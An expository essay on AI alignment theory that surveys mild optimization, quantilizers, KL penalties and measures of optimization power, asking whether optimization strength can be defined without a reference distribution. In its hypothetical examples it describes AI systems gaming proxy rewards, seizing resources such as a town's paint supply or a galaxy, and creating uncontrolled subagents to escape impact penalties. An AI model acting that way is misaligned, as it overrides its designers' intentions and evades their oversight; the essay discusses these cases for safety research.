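# Defining Optimization Strength Without a Reference Distribution

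## Mild optimization and its dependence on a reference distribution

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without searching extreme options for tiny further gains. The term belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their designers intend. The usual example is a request to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops. A system that pursues the request as hard as it can also adds more coats, guards the car against repainting and, with enough power, turns all the matter within its reach into pink cars, because each extra car makes it slightly more certain that at least one pink car exists. The two systems have the same goal but differ in optimization strength, which is how hard they push toward it.

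Designers have reason to want mild optimization because the goal they write down is usually a rough proxy for the one they intend. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives examples. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling on the spot to hit a single boost instead of finishing the race. Simulated walkers, evolved for speed, grew large legs and fell over. A weaker search would probably have missed both tricks and produced behavior closer to racing and walking.

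According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes several ways in which a metric that at first improves a system becomes useless or harmful once people optimize for it strongly enough. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) gives the example of paperclip factories. Among ordinary factories, higher output tends to go with more value to the owner, but a factory with extremely high output is likely to be quite bad by the owner's own standards.

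The harm from optimizing a measure more strongly depends on how its error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the true goal and the measure. If very large discrepancies are rare but not negligible, the highest measured scores may come mostly from error, and optimizing the measure can then work against the goal. The case for mildness is therefore strongest where designers cannot rule out rare, large errors in the measure they specified.

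*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates specifying the right objective from avoiding harm when the objective does not match the designers' intentions. Mild optimization serves the second task. It reduces how hard a system pursues a flawed objective, without correcting the objective itself. This also distinguishes it from low impact, which aims to keep side effects small.

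### Utilities, probabilities and bits

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, so many different utility functions can express the same ordering. The expected utility of a plan with uncertain results is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan that succeeds with probability 0.9999 then has a higher expected utility than one that succeeds with probability 0.999, so an expected utility maximizer will choose the first plan whatever else it involves.

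Each bit represents one halving of probability, so an event of probability 1/2 corresponds to 1 bit and an event of probability 1/1,024, or 1/2¹⁰, to 10 bits. Expressing optimization strength in bits therefore requires probabilities, which come from a reference distribution. This is a probability distribution over actions or outcomes, used as the baseline for measuring how strongly the system has optimized. Authors also call it the base, default or prior distribution.

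### The quantilizer and its guarantee

The best-known formal proposal for mild optimization starts from such a distribution. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced it in 2015 and described it in the paper *Quantilizers*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer selects a random action from the top fraction q of some distribution γ over actions, sorted by expected utility. The distribution might, for example, weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it, which makes the quantilizer a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

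Carey defines the quantilizer exactly by ranking the actions from highest to lowest utility and setting a threshold at the action where their cumulative probability under γ reaches q. Each action above the threshold receives probability γ(a)/q, the action at the threshold receives whatever probability remains, and every action below it receives none. With q = 1, the quantilizer reproduces γ. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the actions with nonzero probability under γ.

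Suppose a system has three ways to get a car painted, and its utility function scores the expected finish. Painting it at home has utility 5 and reference probability 0.70. Taking it to a body shop has utility 8 and probability 0.28. Commandeering the town's paint supply has utility 9 and probability 0.02. A maximizer always commandeers the paint. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 does so with probability 0.02/0.2 = 0.1 and goes to the body shop the rest of the time.

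The rule has a simple consequence: no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. From this the guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be any cost that the utility function leaves out, provided that it is never negative, and write E for an average under the distribution in the subscript, with Q for the quantilizer's own choices:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) · c(a) = E_γ[c] / q

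The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/q times the expected harm under the reference distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If commandeering the paint does 100 units of harm and the other plans do none, the expected harm is 2 under the reference distribution, 10 for the quantilizer with q = 0.2, and 100 for the maximizer. The quantilizer's expected harm in this example equals its upper limit of five times the reference. The main attraction of the approach is that the bound covers harms the designers never thought of, so they don't need to know in advance which plan is harmful.

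Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under these assumptions. An adversary who decides where the hidden cost lies will put all of it on the action whose probability has risen most relative to γ. A strategy can limit the damage only by capping that ratio for every action, and among the strategies that respect a given cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility. No guarantee holds if a strategy can choose an action that has zero probability under γ. Carey points out that this is serious when actions form a continuum, because each single action then has probability zero, and a system that settles on one best action can lose without limit even if its objective includes a term for imitating people.

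The choice of q depends on how far the designers trust the reference. *Another view of quantilizers* treats the utility function as an estimate that overstates the true value by at most k on average under γ, so quantilizing guarantees the expected utility minus k/q. In the car example, if k is 0.1, a quantilizer with q = 0.3 guarantees about 7.7, against 5.8 for following the reference. If the designers trust the reference less and set k to 2, with the same plans and utilities, the quantilizer guarantees only 1.4 and following the reference guarantees 3.9, so they should not optimize at all.

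Even with a good reference, the guarantee requires an upper bound on the hidden part of the value. Carey shows that if unseen effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a harmless average under γ may conceal large gains and losses that cancel, and only exact imitation of γ retains a guarantee. If losses are bounded but gains are not, either full optimization or imitation gives a better guarantee than anything in between. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that quantilizing afresh at each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the reference.

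Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy reward that differed from the intended one. In Hopper, for example, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, when the intended task was to move forward without falling. The quantilizers learned from recorded human play: 901 runs of a game in which a car must climb out of a valley, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of a pinball game. In all three environments, the system that maximized the proxy scored high on it and low on the intended task, and the quantilizers did better. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so the experiments support the general idea more than they support the theorem. The quantilizers had only samples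 of human play and no access to the underlying distribution, which may account for part of the gap.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models often use a reference distribution in another form. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns from a reward that reflects people's judgments of its answers, and a common version of the method subtracts a penalty when the model drifts from its starting point. If π is the model's policy, meaning the probability that it gives to each action, training aims to maximize

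E_π[U] − β · KL(π ‖ γ), where KL(π ‖ γ) = Σ π(a) · log₂(π(a)/γ(a))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures in bits how far π departs from γ, and it is zero when they are the same. β sets how much utility the objective subtracts for each bit. The best policy under this objective multiplies each action's reference probability by 2^(U(a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An action with zero probability under γ therefore still has zero probability under the best policy, and of two actions with equal utility, the one more likely under γ remains more likely.

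A quantilizer's divergence from γ is never more than log₂(1/q) bits. The converse does not hold, because the KL divergence is an average and can be small even when a policy departs greatly from the reference on a single action. Take a policy that follows the reference 99% of the time and otherwise picks a plan whose reference probability is 2^−100. Its divergence is about 0.92 bits, below the 1-bit limit for a quantilizer with q = 1/2. Yet the policy picks that plan more than 2^93 times as often as the reference does. If that plan carries the hidden cost, a small KL divergence gives no protection comparable to Taylor's bound.

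### One plan, two measurements

Both methods measure departure from γ, so changing γ alone can change the result a great deal. Suppose a system has 1,024 possible plans for the car and always picks plan A. The KL divergence then reduces to a single term, log₂(1/γ(A)). This is 10 bits if γ is uniform (each plan has probability 1/1,024) but only 1 bit if γ gives A a probability of one half, even though the system carries out the same plan with the same consequences in both cases.

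A quantilizer for which A is the top plan shows the same shift. It picks A every time at q = 1/1,024 under the uniform reference, and already at q = 1/2 under the other one. Now let plan A do 1,000 units of hidden damage and let the other plans do none:

| Reference probability of A | KL divergence | Multiplier 1/q | Expected damage under the reference | Bound on the damage from always choosing A |
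|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 | about 0.98 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |

The guarantee is correct in both rows and gives the same 1,000 units. But the number of bits, which looks like a measure of strength, has fallen from 10 to 1, while the danger now comes from the reference distribution, which the number of bits does not measure. A low number of bits is therefore reassuring only to someone who already knows that the reference is safe.

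The uniform distribution gives every plan equal probability, but it doesn't avoid the problem, because it depends on what counts as one plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a mathematical study of decision rules, defines its quantilizers over a uniform base. If someone divides plan A into 1,023 versions that differ only in the order of the brush strokes, and leaves the other 1,023 plans whole, a uniform distribution over the new list gives the versions of A a combined probability of one half. This change in how plans are counted is enough to reduce the 10 bits to 1 again.

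### Where a trusted reference might come from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an analysis of agents that are part of the world they act on, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, so nobody needs to inspect each apple. It then asks where "trusted" distributions would come from and how to estimate their expected error.

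The reference distribution is usually human behaviour. MIRI gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer. If people would rarely try to lower cancer rates by spreading another terminal illness, a quantilizer is less likely to adopt that strategy, even if a badly written goal rates it highly. However, nobody can write down the full distribution of human actions. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by training a generative model on human-written text, asking it how a good person would carry out the task, drawing many answers and keeping the best. But the model might also imitate someone who only believes he is good or, in rarer outputs, a deceptive AI posing as a capable and well-meaning scientist.

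If the reference distribution contains dangerous plans, a quantilizer can select them, and it can make them more common. Suppose dangerous plans make up 1% of the reference distribution and outscore all other plans on the stated goal. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a dangerous plan 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always does. Taylor's theorem still holds, because expected harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q, but the safety argument also assumes that the reference distribution does little harm on average, which is false here.

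A very cautious reference has the opposite problem. An ordinary person is very unlikely to take over the world, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that they are equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, so a system that stays close to ordinary behaviour will do neither. Lowering q makes the system more capable but weakens the guarantee. It also takes more computation, since 10 bits of selection require about 1,024 samples and 20 bits require about a million. The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying generative model. One reader replied that quantilizers should be compared with systems that use no generative model at all, and that the trade-off between filtering and safety matters less than the chance that the training distribution was never safe. On either view, most of the safety has to come from the reference distribution.

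The person who asked for a pink car wanted a system that paints the car and stops. They would hardly expect the difference between that system and a relentless one to depend on a reference distribution, a list of plans and probabilities that somebody else chose. Can optimization strength be defined without that choice?

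## What a reference-free definition would have to achieve

A definition of optimization strength is reference-free if it needs no reference distribution chosen from outside. What it would have to achieve depends on how much of that choice must be eliminated, and three kinds of definition fit the description.

A distribution-free definition contains no probability distribution over actions or outcomes. It could, for example, measure the energy a system uses or count the plans it compares before choosing one.

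A problem-fixed definition contains a distribution, but the task determines it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), for example, scores a system by how much better one can predict its behavior by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it picks uniformly at random from the available actions. Anyone who knows the available actions therefore knows the distribution.

A system-fixed definition takes the distribution from the system itself, for example from what happens when the system does nothing. The online essay *Towards Measures of Optimisation* comes close to this by assuming a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent our beliefs about what will happen if we do not act.

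Problem-fixed definitions move the choice to the list of actions, and the brush-stroke example showed how much that list can matter. System-fixed definitions still need someone to decide what counts as doing nothing. One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that finding the right default is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to write down a distribution that reflects this, we must already know what makes some goals harder than others, which is close to what we want to learn from the measure.

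A reasonable standard is that two people who independently apply the definition to the same description of a system and its task should get the same number. A uniform distribution over the legal moves in a chess position meets this standard because the rules of chess determine the moves, but a uniform distribution over ways to get a car painted does not, because two people could list different ways.

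### Strength is relative to a goal

Any of these kinds of definition still needs a goal as an input, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. For example, every policy is optimal for the function that assigns 1 to whatever that policy would do in each situation and 0 to everything else.

The mild painter gives the car one coat and stops. It is mild toward the utility function U, which is 1 if at least one car is pink. But it perfectly maximizes another utility function V, which is 1 if the painter applies one coat and then stops, and 0 otherwise. Randomizing does not prevent an agent from being a perfect maximizer of some utility function. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 went to the body shop nine times in ten and otherwise commandeered the town's paint. It fully maximizes any utility function that gives both plans utility 1 and painting at home utility 0.

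The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this fact to argue that a system can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed in any ordinary sense. An online reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts the logic but holds that it misses an important connection between coherent preferences and goal-directed behavior. One way to make the idea of a maximizer more informative is to allow only utilities over states of the world, not over the system's own movements. The painter that walks away is then not maximizing the probability of a car with exactly one pink coat, because a system that did so would also stand guard over the car. But this approach requires someone to decide which goals are admissible.

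Strength therefore depends on both the system and the goal. If we removed the goal by taking a system's highest score over all possible utility functions, any definition that gives maximizers the top score would also give it to every system that acts predictably, including one that does nothing. Mildness is also relative to a goal, which limits what it guarantees. A factory that maximizes paperclips and happens to leave one car pink may count as mild toward U.

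*Measuring Goal-Directedness* takes the goal as an explicit input. In its example, the utility is +1 if the agent obtains a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise. For each attainable level of expected utility, the method constructs the most random policy that attains it, then compares these policies with the agent's behavior. An agent can therefore count as goal-directed without being optimal. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese is also easy to predict from the same utility function, and the paper acknowledges that one might want to give it a negative score. A measure of optimization strength would have to do so, because the agent is working against the goal.

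### Inferring the goal from behavior

Designers who write U themselves can supply the goal. If they don't know a system's goal, they would have to infer it, and behavior alone isn't enough to do that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* while studying how a machine might learn what people want by watching them.

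They split an agent into a reward function R, which contains the agent's goals, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π. To prove it, they choose the planner that outputs π for every reward function.

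Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple, and each implies a different optimization strength for the same behavior:

| Planner | Reward function | Push toward that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | As strong as possible |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | As strong as possible, in the wrong direction |

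More observation cannot decide between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. The same ambiguity affects mildness. A painter that succeeds 95% of the time may be a capable system that stops early or a less capable one that is optimizing as hard as it can, and the two would behave very differently with more computing power.

Choosing the simplest compatible pair, as Occam's razor recommends, would probably not select the pair people consider reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any compatible pair is enough to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three pairs in the table can each be built from π with a few short instructions, so they are all close to the minimum. The reasonable pair is probably more complex, because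 it has to specify every human bias and its size, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last claim as a conjecture, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative.

Critics reply that the argument proves too much. Physicists divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, and they could also divide it degenerately, into an empty void and a single law that lists everything that happens afterwards. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. Perhaps the shortest way to generate human behavior does involve human goals and planning, in which case the reasonable pair would be the simplest. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it is weaker against another of the paper's results, that reversing both the planner and the reward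 function produces the same behavior at almost the same complexity. Simplicity therefore hardly distinguishes an agent that pursues R well from one that pursues the opposite of R badly.

The complexity of a pair also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an extremely long code. They get their result by considering only languages that express a few basic operations briefly. A reference-free definition based on complexity could therefore still depend on an outside choice, with the language taking the place of the reference distribution.

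Looking inside the system helps more. Two programs can behave identically even though one looks up its answers in a table and the other scores a thousand plans and takes the best. Anyone who can read the code can tell them apart. If the code contains an explicit utility function and a search routine, the reader can also identify the goal. A trained neural network has no such labels. An engineer may find two interacting parts and still not know which to call preferences and which beliefs, unless she assumes something further, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about likely rewards and approximate rationality "normative", since no observation can supply them. People must already share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational.

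The result is therefore a serious obstacle to measuring the strength of an unfamiliar system. It is a smaller obstacle to designing a mild system, because the designers specify U, though they still have to check that the system they trained pursues it.

### How far frame-dependence extends

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, an arbitrary set of prior commitments. It describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, which is nearly what a measure of optimization strength should quantify. The paper takes four conditions for agency, mostly from earlier work in philosophy, and tries to show that each requires such a commitment.

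An agent needs a boundary between itself and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. For a learning program, the boundary can enclose the random-number generator and all the layers of its network, or only the last few layers. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change with this choice.

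An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall being knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Existing methods for finding agents in a causal model give answers that depend on which variables the model includes. Third, an agent must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. Finally, an agent must adapt to its inputs. A fixed rule that maps each input to an action looks adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but looks rigid if we treat the rule as a single unchanging behavior.

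Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical. They give no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof, so they have not shown that a reference-free measure of strength is impossible. Parts of their argument about agency also apply to strength. Strength is relative to a goal, as already discussed for U and V. The boundary matters as much for strength as for agency, because the strength of a painter that hires a more powerful painter depends on whether both count as one system. The source of action matters when the outcome would have happened anyway. If a neighbor was about to paint the car pink, an observer must decide how much of the result to credit to the system. Adaptivity seems less important, because a system that works out one plan in advance and then carries it out blindly may still be a very strong optimizer.

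None of these commitments is a probability distribution, however. A train's speed also depends on a frame. It is zero for a passenger and perhaps 100 kilometers an hour for someone on the platform, but neither observer needs a distribution to measure it, and they can convert one figure into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no comparable conversion for agency, and they leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Their argument counts against treating strength as a property of a system in isolation, but it is compatible with a measure that takes a goal and a boundary as inputs and needs no outside distribution.

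### Requirements

A measure should not change when only the description of the problem changes, and utilities are the clearest case. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that anyone whose choices among gambles satisfy some weak conditions of rationality acts as if maximizing expected utility. But it determines the utility function only up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant. U and 10U + 7 describe the same preferences, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that only ratios of differences in utility are real. In the car example, the step from the body shop (8) to commandeering the paint (9) is one third of the step from home (5) to the body shop, and it remains one third when the utilities become 57, 87 and 97. A measure with positive affine invariance gives the same result for both sets of numbers. The KL penalty lacks this invariance. If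 someone multiplies the utilities by 10 and leaves β alone, the best policy moves as far from the reference as it would have with a tenth of the original β. The quantilizer does not change, because it uses only the ranking of actions.

Relabelling outcomes should not change the measured optimization strength either, even if the new list splits one outcome into several, as the brush strokes did with plan A. Merging all outcomes with equal utility would go too far. In the pink car example, it would leave only two outcomes, pink and not pink, so the definition could not distinguish one painted car in a garage from a galaxy full of them.

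Designers also need a setting they can adjust. The article *Mild optimization* on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, calls for a mildness parameter that stays stable as the system operates. Painting a car takes very little optimization and curing cancer takes a lot, so a definition that only classifies systems as mild or not mild would either rule out the cure or allow far too much optimization for the car. Ideally, a given setting would mean the same thing in both tasks.

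A definition must not turn into a measure of low impact. Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023) describes a low-impact action as one that makes little difference to the world compared with what would otherwise have happened. One of its examples, taken from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. This requires technology far beyond today's, so a system could succeed with almost no side effects while optimizing extremely hard. Conversely, Arbital notes that a system that isn't trying very hard might come across an easy plan that turns galaxies into pink cars.

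The two properties also protect against different failures. A system that minimizes its impact as hard as it can will try to improve even the twentieth decimal place of its impact score, and if the score contains a subtle flaw, the system is likely to find it. A mild optimizer is less likely to do so. Arbital therefore recommends both properties, together with a small and clearly achievable goal.

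Low impact would not remove the outside choice either, because it needs a default world to compare with. Naiff and Goel examine three candidates for that default. If it is the world as it was when the system was switched on, the system has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is the world in which the system never acted, the system has a reason to reverse its own past actions, even when doing so causes harm. If it is the world in which the system stops acting from this moment, a self-driving car entering a curve compares its options with the crash that would happen if it stopped steering. Measuring impact also requires human judgment. A system might calculate that its actions will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years, and if impact is measured by the amount of mass displaced, the death of every human being would be trivial by comparison.

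Finally, the measure has to count optimizers that the system creates. Arbital observes that a sufficiently advanced intelligence may build a second AI to do the work, since this takes only limited effort. The first AI should not count as mild if the second optimizes hard, though it might if the second is equally mild. The measure also has to count daemons, which are optimizers that arise as a by-product inside the system or in its surroundings. It is hard to decide where to stop counting, because even installing a thermostat forces one part of the world toward a particular temperature.

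Work on low impact shows how easily a definition can miss this. Naiff and Goel report that some impact measures consider only what the agent itself can do. If such a measure penalizes gaining abilities, the agent can avoid the penalty by creating a subagent it doesn't control and letting the subagent gain them. Penalties for losing abilities don't have this loophole. For mild optimization, the problem raises the question of reflective stability, which is whether an agent approves only successors and self-modifications that keep the trait in question.

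### Five test cases

The car painter has a plan that will make at least one car pink with probability 0.999. A second plan raises this to 0.9999 but uses up a galaxy. A good definition should give the second plan a far higher strength than the first, even though it adds only 0.0009 to the probability of success.

The coin guard must ensure that a particular coin does not land heads on its next flip. It vaporizes the coin. Then it builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's energy, to power an endless search for evidence that someone tricked it and the coin still exists. The goal is modest, since a fair coin left alone would meet it half the time, but the system is clearly optimizing very hard.

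In the third case, an agent stands in front of two adjacent buttons. One produces the best possible world by the agent's own standards, and the other produces a taco. The reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* who raised this case thought the two presses were about equally hard from the agent's point of view, and found it odd to credit one with vastly more optimization. Someone who cares about how far the agent moves the world, rather than how difficult the move was, could reasonably disagree.

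Two tasks each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Vastly more strings qualify for the second task, yet it seems to need much more optimization, because a few lines of code can solve the first by printing ten million zeros.

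The lazy agent has an ordinary task and a limited willingness to work. It notices that starting a maximizer is easier than doing the task, so it starts one and does nothing more. The agent makes little effort, but the maximizer pursues the goal without limit. The definition should count what the maximizer does when measuring the agent's optimization strength.

It is hard for a definition to fit both the lazy agent and the agent at the buttons. Both perform one easy action with enormous consequences, yet we intuitively rate pressing the button as weak optimization and starting the maximizer as strong optimization. The difference seems to be that a search follows when the maximizer starts but not when the button is pressed. But the case does not specify how the button produces the best possible world. If it switches on a machine that searches for that world, the two agents have done the same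 thing.

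## Optimization power as the rarity of the outcome

The best-known attempt to quantify optimization strength uses the rarity of the result. Yudkowsky proposed it in 2008, first in *Optimization* and then at more length in *Measuring Optimization Power*. A strong optimizer achieves a result that only a small fraction of the possible outcomes would match. For example, a Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would give a vehicle, let alone one as good as the Corolla. Some arrangements would give a better car, so the Corolla is not optimal, but its designers still had to find one of a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements.

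To calculate the optimization power of a result, rank all possible outcomes by how well they meet the goal, find the share that are at least as good as the one achieved, and take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share:

OP(x) = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes)

Suppose there are eight outcomes, with no ties. Only one is as good as the best, so the best scores −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. Two are at least as good as the second best, which therefore scores 2 bits. The fourth best scores 1 bit and the worst scores 0. A one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Someone who picked outcomes at random would need 2^OP tries on average to do as well.

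The calculation uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the measure has positive affine invariance. It also needs no information about how the system works. Scores on independent tasks add up. For example, a result in the top quarter of one task (2 bits) and one in the top eighth of another (3 bits) together have a share of 1/32, or 5 bits. But a machine that solves the same puzzle twice therefore scores twice as many bits, although it is no stronger. To measure the machine rather than its record, one can average the score over the outcomes it tends to produce, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* does for actions.

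An outcome can score bits of optimization through luck alone. In *draft introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair (2023) gives the example of three fair coin flips where more heads are better. Three heads score 3 bits, two heads score 1 bit and one head scores 0.19 bits, so the flips average about 0.82 bits with nobody optimizing. Altair is unsure what to make of this and puts more weight on the difference in bits between two states. Going from one head to three is worth log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, keeping the same number of heads is worth nothing, and losing heads is worth a negative amount.

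### Where the reference distribution enters

The formula mentions no probabilities, so it may look distribution-free. But counting outcomes gives each of them the same weight, which amounts to using a uniform reference distribution. Yudkowsky is open about this. He asks for a measure on the space of outcomes, meaning a rule that assigns a size to each set of them, and treats counting as the simplest case. Written for any reference distribution γ over outcomes, the formula becomes

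OP(x) = −log₂ γ(all outcomes at least as good as x)

Even when the number of outcomes is finite, we have to choose how to list them, as the brush strokes showed. Stuart Armstrong gave another example in 2012, crediting the point to a reader, Tim Tyler. An agent must print a whole number, zero or above, and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. It scores 33.2 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and 66.4 if it can handle twenty. The score rises because the second printer allows many more bad outcomes, even though the task is no harder.

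Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose larger whole numbers are better, there is no upper limit, and the system prints one million. Infinitely many numbers are better and only a million are worse, so the share that is at least as good is effectively 1 and the score is 0 bits. Printing a trillion would also score 0. Getting a useful score requires weighting the numbers unequally.

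A uniform distribution can be defined on a continuous scale, but its meaning depends on which scale is chosen. Suppose the system that paints the car is judged by how well the finish lasts. Let x be the probability that the finish survives one winter. If winters are independent, the probability that it survives ten is x¹⁰. Both quantities run from 0 to 1 and rank all paint jobs in the same order. The system achieves x = 0.9.

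An observer who knows nothing else about paint might treat x as uniform. The probability of doing at least this well is then 0.1, which gives 3.32 bits. Another observer who knows just as little might instead treat the ten-winter figure as uniform. For the same paint job, that figure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the probability of doing at least as well is about 0.65 and the score is 0.62 bits.

| Quantity treated as uniform | Probability of doing at least as well as x = 0.9 | Optimization power |
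|---|---|---|
| x^(1/10) | 0.0105 | 6.58 bits |
| x | 0.1 | 3.32 bits |
| x¹⁰ | 0.651 | 0.62 bits |

Using other powers of x, we could get any positive score. Altair notes that stretching or shrinking the scale leaves the score unchanged as long as the order and the underlying probabilities stay the same. The scores differ here because the observers disagree about which quantity is uniform, and the task does not determine which one is. The measure therefore fails the standard that two people with the same description should get the same number, unless the description includes a distribution.

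Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, defines a bit of optimization only where the state space has a probability measure. Its page *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that without one, an ordering of the states is enough to tell whether a system is moving up the ranking, but usually not whether it is optimizing more strongly than another system.

### The painter and the coin guard

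In the pink car case, the ranking has only two levels, pink and not pink. Suppose the car would have turned pink anyway with probability 1/1,000, perhaps because of an eccentric neighbor. A pink car then scores 9.97 bits and a failure scores 0. Averaged over success and failure, the plan that works with probability 0.999 scores 9.956 bits, and the one that uses up a galaxy to reach 0.9999 scores 9.965, which is less than a hundredth of a bit more.

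Yudkowsky also describes a version that scores a plan by the share of plans with at least as much expected utility. If one plan in a thousand reaches 0.999 and one in a trillion reaches 0.9999, the scores are about 10 and 40 bits, which is much closer to intuition. However, this version needs a distribution over plans, so the brush-stroke problem returns. It also gives the galaxy plan no more bits than a plan that needs few resources, such as applying a better primer, if both have the same probability of success.

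The coin guard scores even lower on the version for outcomes. Since a fair coin left alone meets the goal half the time, the guard can score at most about 1 bit. It gets nearly all of that by vaporizing the coin, and the Dyson sphere adds almost nothing. A one-bit limit on optimization power would therefore have permitted the Dyson sphere. The score depends on how rare the goal is under the reference distribution, so an easy goal keeps it low however far the system goes to be sure of meeting it.

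### The two strings

The string task has the opposite problem. There are 2^10,000,000 possible strings, so either of the two constant strings scores 9,999,999 bits. The song scores less because it is a larger target, although it is much harder to produce than a string of zeros.

Yudkowsky replied that the constant string looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it and don't notice the work their minds do in finding it. Someone who tried strings at random, and learned only whether each one passed, would find the constant string harder to hit than a song. A different kind of mind might struggle to find the program but find it very easy to sing MP3 files. Yudkowsky therefore treats optimization power as the basic quantity, and how impressive a result seems to people as a more complicated one that depends on how humans narrow a search. For example, people find thousands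 of solutions from one obvious program no more impressive than writing the program.

Another reader objected that the measure ignores the shape of the search space. Walking uphill always reaches the highest point of a landscape with a single hill, but in a landscape of the same size with many hills, it usually ends on a lower peak. If the highest points are equally rare, reaching either one scores the same, even though the landscape with many hills seems to need a stronger optimizer.

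Yudkowsky answered that this would measure how much effort something takes, whereas he only wanted to integrate over a measure. The difficulty of a landscape depends on the search method, since one method may get stuck where another succeeds immediately. He added that a program can now play provably correct checkers from the standard opening. If we subtract everything a known procedure can do, he argued, we seem forced to conclude that checkers requires no optimization power.

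This is a good reason to distinguish power from effort, but it doesn't remove the searcher from the definition. A score of 9,999,999 bits corresponds to a searcher that draws strings from the uniform distribution. A searcher that ran random short programs would find the constant string quickly, and universal priors turn this idea into a reference distribution by favoring outputs with short programs. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) shows how much the choice of reference distribution matters. Someone can set up a subtraction problem and a hard logic problem so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. The measure then gives a pocket calculator the same score as a machine that can solve logic problems nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

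### The buttons and the lazy agent

Under a uniform distribution over possible worlds, a button that produces the best possible world scores vastly higher than one that produces a taco. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed this case and called the measure "behaviorist" because it depends only on which state results, not on how the agent got there. The reader was also hesitant about someone who is maximally happy watching television at home. That person may be at the top of their own ranking every evening, but it seems strange to say they have a lot of optimization power.

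Ignoring how the agent got there is useful when the agent delegates. If the lazy agent starts a maximizer, the measure counts the outcome the maximizer produces, however little the agent did. A designer worried about runaway systems would probably accept too high a score for the button in order to catch such cases.

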